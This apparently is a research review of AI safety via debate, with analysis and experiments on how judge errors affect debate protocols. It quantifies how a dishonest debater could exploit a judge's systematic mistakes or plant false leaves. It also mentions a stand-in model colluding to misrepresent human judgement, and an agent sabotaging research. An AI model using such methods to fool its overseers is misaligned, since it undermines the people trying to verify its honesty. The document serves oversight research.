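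If the challenger makes only some of the choices, its success depends on where the judge's mistakes lie. Suppose the 20 questions the judge gets wrong form two whole groups of ten under the same first-round subclaim. Controlling the first choice alone then raises the chance of error to 20 per cent, and controlling the first two raises it to 100, but controlling only the last gains nothing. If the mistakes are instead scattered evenly, at most one to a group, the first choice alone gains nothing and the last alone raises the chance to 20 per cent. People's mistakes often share a topic, and a decomposition tends to keep a topic together, so the challenger may be able to do most of the steering with the early choices.

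Training rewards debaters for winning, so they can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without being told where the judge is weak. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI systems are trained to do safety research, the mistakes left after training will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. An opponent helps only partly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI judge supplied the rewards, and training with debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the best accuracy reached with rewards from such a judge and the best reached with rewards based on the correct answers.

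### A random draw from a bad set of questions

A random draw prevents the challenger from steering the debate to the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, but the claimant writes the questions. A dishonest claimant can fill the argument with false leaves that the judge will accept, and the draw will then keep selecting them.

It doesn't take many of them. A false claim that needs a majority and has 66 of 99 subclaims in support requires at least 17 false ones. If each false subclaim rests on 99 more in the same way, three rounds require

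17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913

false leaves out of 970,299, or 0.5 per cent. If the judge wrongly accepts exactly those, no draw can expose the lie, in 191 debates or in 191,000. The judge may be right about every other leaf, and so be 99.5 per cent accurate over the whole argument.

The same calculation gives 17 per cent for one round and 2.9 per cent for two. Extra rounds may make each leaf question easier to judge, but they also let mistakes on a smaller share of questions decide the outcome.

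A claimant who needs thousands of suitable falsehoods might get most of them from a single misconception. If readers rarely notice a certain statistical error, for example, the claimant can look for papers that contain it. The lottery still protects against a claimant who doesn't know which questions the judge will get wrong, or who can't fit enough of them into a valid argument.

### What repetition does to an honest claimant

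Random mistakes cause a different problem. In the three-round lottery, a lying claimant may lose only one debate in 64, so the series runs to 191 debates and a single loss counts as defeat. That is fair to an honest claimant only if the judge never rejects a true leaf. If the judge rejects true leaves 1 per cent of the time, independently in each debate, the chance that an honest claimant survives the series is

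0.99^191 ≈ 15%.

The rule would therefore convict about 85 per cent of honest claimants. To bring that below 5 per cent, the judge would have to reject no more than about one true leaf in 3,700.

Accepting false leaves does far less damage if the errors are random than if a debater can steer the debate towards them. If the judge accepted a random fifth of false leaves, it would take 239 debates to catch a liar as reliably as 191 debates with a perfect judge.

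One set of experiments suggests that AI judges more often make the less damaging mistake, endorsing a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge did this in 8.3 to 18.5 per cent of all cases across five debate conditions, and rejected a correct answer in 0 to 7.5 per cent. The judge was assessing whole programs and puzzle answers, and a leaf question should be easier. Still, assuming a 1 per cent error rate on true leaves doesn't look pessimistic.

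The obvious fix is to convict a debater only after several losses. The table assumes that the judge misjudges 1 per cent of true leaves and 1 per cent of false ones, and that the liar has hidden the false answers as well as the rules allow.

| Debates | Losses that count as defeat | Honest claimants convicted | Liars who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 1 | 85% | 1% |
| 191 | 2 | 57% | 4% |
| 191 | 3 | 30% | 14% |
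| 191 | 5 | 4% | 47% |
| 900 | 15 | 4% | 3% |

With 191 debates, no threshold on the number of losses works well for telling honest claimants from liars, because an honest claimant loses about 2 debates on average and a liar about 5. With 900 debates, the averages are 9 and 23, so a threshold of 15 can separate them. If the judge were wrong 5 per cent of the time, telling them apart would take roughly 2,900 debates.

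The threshold also has to match the judge's error rate. If the true rate is 2 per cent instead of 1, the rule of 15 losses in 900 convicts about 79 per cent of honest claimants. Setting the threshold therefore requires knowing how often the judge rejects true leaves in debates of this kind.

An average rate may not be enough either. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject a fifth of the leaves in one honest argument out of 20 and none in the other 19. The average is still 1 per cent, but 19 claimants win every debate and the twentieth loses about 180 out of 900, which is more than any sensible threshold would allow. Uneven errors can also help a liar. If the judge accepts all of the liar's false leaves, the liar loses only as often as an honest claimant does, so counting losses can't tell them apart. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in its forum version, treats this as a general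 obstacle, because debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving looks for a protocol that works even though people make some mistakes in unknown places. He starts from the full tree of arguments, with a person answering every leaf question. Asking each question enough times averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which the tree can tolerate only by relying on other questions. Irving therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some range, without assuming which ones.

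The challenger then chooses a classifier, a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the challenger answers it in the judge's place. If a false claim depends on questions people get wrong, an honest challenger can mark those questions and answer them correctly. A dishonest challenger will mark the questions that matter most to a true claim and answer them falsely. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claimant can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors in any fraction ε of the questions.

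That is a demanding test. If the range consists of the argument's own leaves and ε is 2 per cent, a challenger could overturn any 20 leaves in the 1,000-leaf example. If the claim needed every leaf, overturning one would be enough to defeat it. Even the three-round argument with 66 of 99 subclaims in support would fail the test, since overturning 0.5 per cent of its leaves can reverse the result.

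The harder problem is choosing the range of questions that ε covers. If ε is 1 per cent and the range is a million ordinary questions, the challenger may mark 10,000. An honest challenger can then mark all the bad leaves, even if the claimant has learned to pick leaves that people get wrong. But a dishonest challenger can also mark every leaf of an honest argument with 1,000 leaves, using only a tenth of the allowance. If the range is instead the questions that trained debaters actually produce, researchers can at least observe those questions. They still have to assume that people get few of them wrong, and training may have made that assumption false.

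In a commenter's extreme version of the objection, the debate is about whether a certain computer program ever stops running, and ε is measured over questions about all possible programs. Only a tiny fraction of those questions are relevant to this program, so the challenger can overturn every useful answer, and an honest claimant who can't prove the result unaided will lose.

Commenters also asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The proposer of this second method admitted that it wasn't amazing, and it shows only how much protection the system can have while still making progress, not how much it needs.

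A classifier that covers every possible question is also too large to write down. Irving avoids this by using the saved copies that OpenAI used for cross-examination. A copy of the challenger, saved at the start, is used to decide whether to mark each question. Testing it on a random sample shows whether it marks too many. But the copy has to work out in advance where people will go wrong anywhere in the argument. Irving would have liked to build the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can ask the same questions, and he didn't see how to divide the allowance of marked questions among them. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

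### The safety case's condition on human input

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, where it might work on a question for 12 hours and return something like a research paper. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. One condition for this is "good human input", meaning that people, or models that imitate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to judge in debates.

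This condition applies to both the people who judge and the model that stands in for them. Researchers could test the people by running trial debates in mathematics and comparing their verdicts with known answers. Good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers, where researchers can look only for biases they already know about. It is unclear how low the rate of systematic error has to be. The model might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues hope that tests could show that it can't do this, since it doesn't have to be superhuman.

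They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. To improve it, they suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge. Blocking is close to Irving's proposal and has the same problem, because a dishonest debater could block the honest side's best evidence. The rule would need a limit, which someone would have to set.

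Random errors worry Buhl and colleagues less, because they should average out during training. That is reasonable for rewards averaged over many debates, but not for the check they propose for finished papers. A version of the model debates the paper n times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a sound paper had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing each debate, it would fail a check of 100 debates 63 per cent of the time. Rejecting sound papers is safer than using bad ones, but it makes the agent much less useful.

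The sketch relies on the setting to limit the harm from the systematic errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as the agent could cause, and argue that sabotaging research would take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run. Wiping the data centre after every run makes it harder for errors to build up. This is a sensible way to handle worst-case errors, but they acknowledge that it fails in any setting where a few wrong verdicts could be disastrous. They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument.

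### How people and models judged two sets of debates

Human judgement enters at every stage of AI training, but *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) finds that the cognitive and social side of that judgement has received very little study. Two experiments from October 2026 studied judges of AI debates, but neither let the debaters choose a subclaim to recurse on. Both therefore measured the judge's errors on material that the researchers chose.

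In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, with three speeches each. The researchers then rewrote only one side's later speeches, in a style meant to exploit one of four known biases. They rewrote the truthful side in half of the altered debates and the false side in the rest. Including the originals, there were 68 debates about four stories. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

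The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is the shift from a neutral debate, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changes the result by about 17 points. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others.

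The result is good evidence that style still affects judges when an opponent can reply. But 8.6 points may overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. A debater trained against a particular judge, though, might do better than these general-purpose rewrites.

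The study also found that people were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the difference could be due to the stories rather than the order.

Focusing on physical evidence might help judges. People whose explanations focused on it were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that directing people to physical evidence would make them more accurate, since the better judges may have been the ones who noticed it.

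Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether a debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The human part of the study had 507 participants, divided among several formats.

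People who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. A judge as unreliable as the people who saw a debate could not settle the leaf questions of a recursive debate, though those should be narrower than the ones tested here.

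The results for AI judges depended heavily on the model:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models started with much higher scores than the people, probably because their training data included the facts, so most had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with true beliefs and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent with false beliefs. The instructions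 also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some of these differences may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence. UK AISI lists how to weight judges' responses as one of its research problems. But voting only cancels out mistakes that judges don't share, and enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven brought no reliable gain.

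A single judge's confidence also helped predict whether the judge was right. Of the judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence after the debate, 75 per cent were right, but only about a quarter of all judgements were that confident. A protocol could send the less confident cases to a more expert judge. A dishonest debater would then have reason to look for questions on which the judge is both wrong and confident.

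Carro and colleagues say their results concern average-case robustness, because their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements. They contrast this with work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who argue that what matters in recursive debate is how well the judge does on the worst claims an opponent can reach, and suggest juries as a remedy.

In Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate, the claimant chose the subclaim. But Guan and Hou treated the judge models' verdicts as correct, because they reasoned that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions. Since their claimants also barely learned, the experiment hardly tests whether a skilled claimant would find the judge's mistakes.
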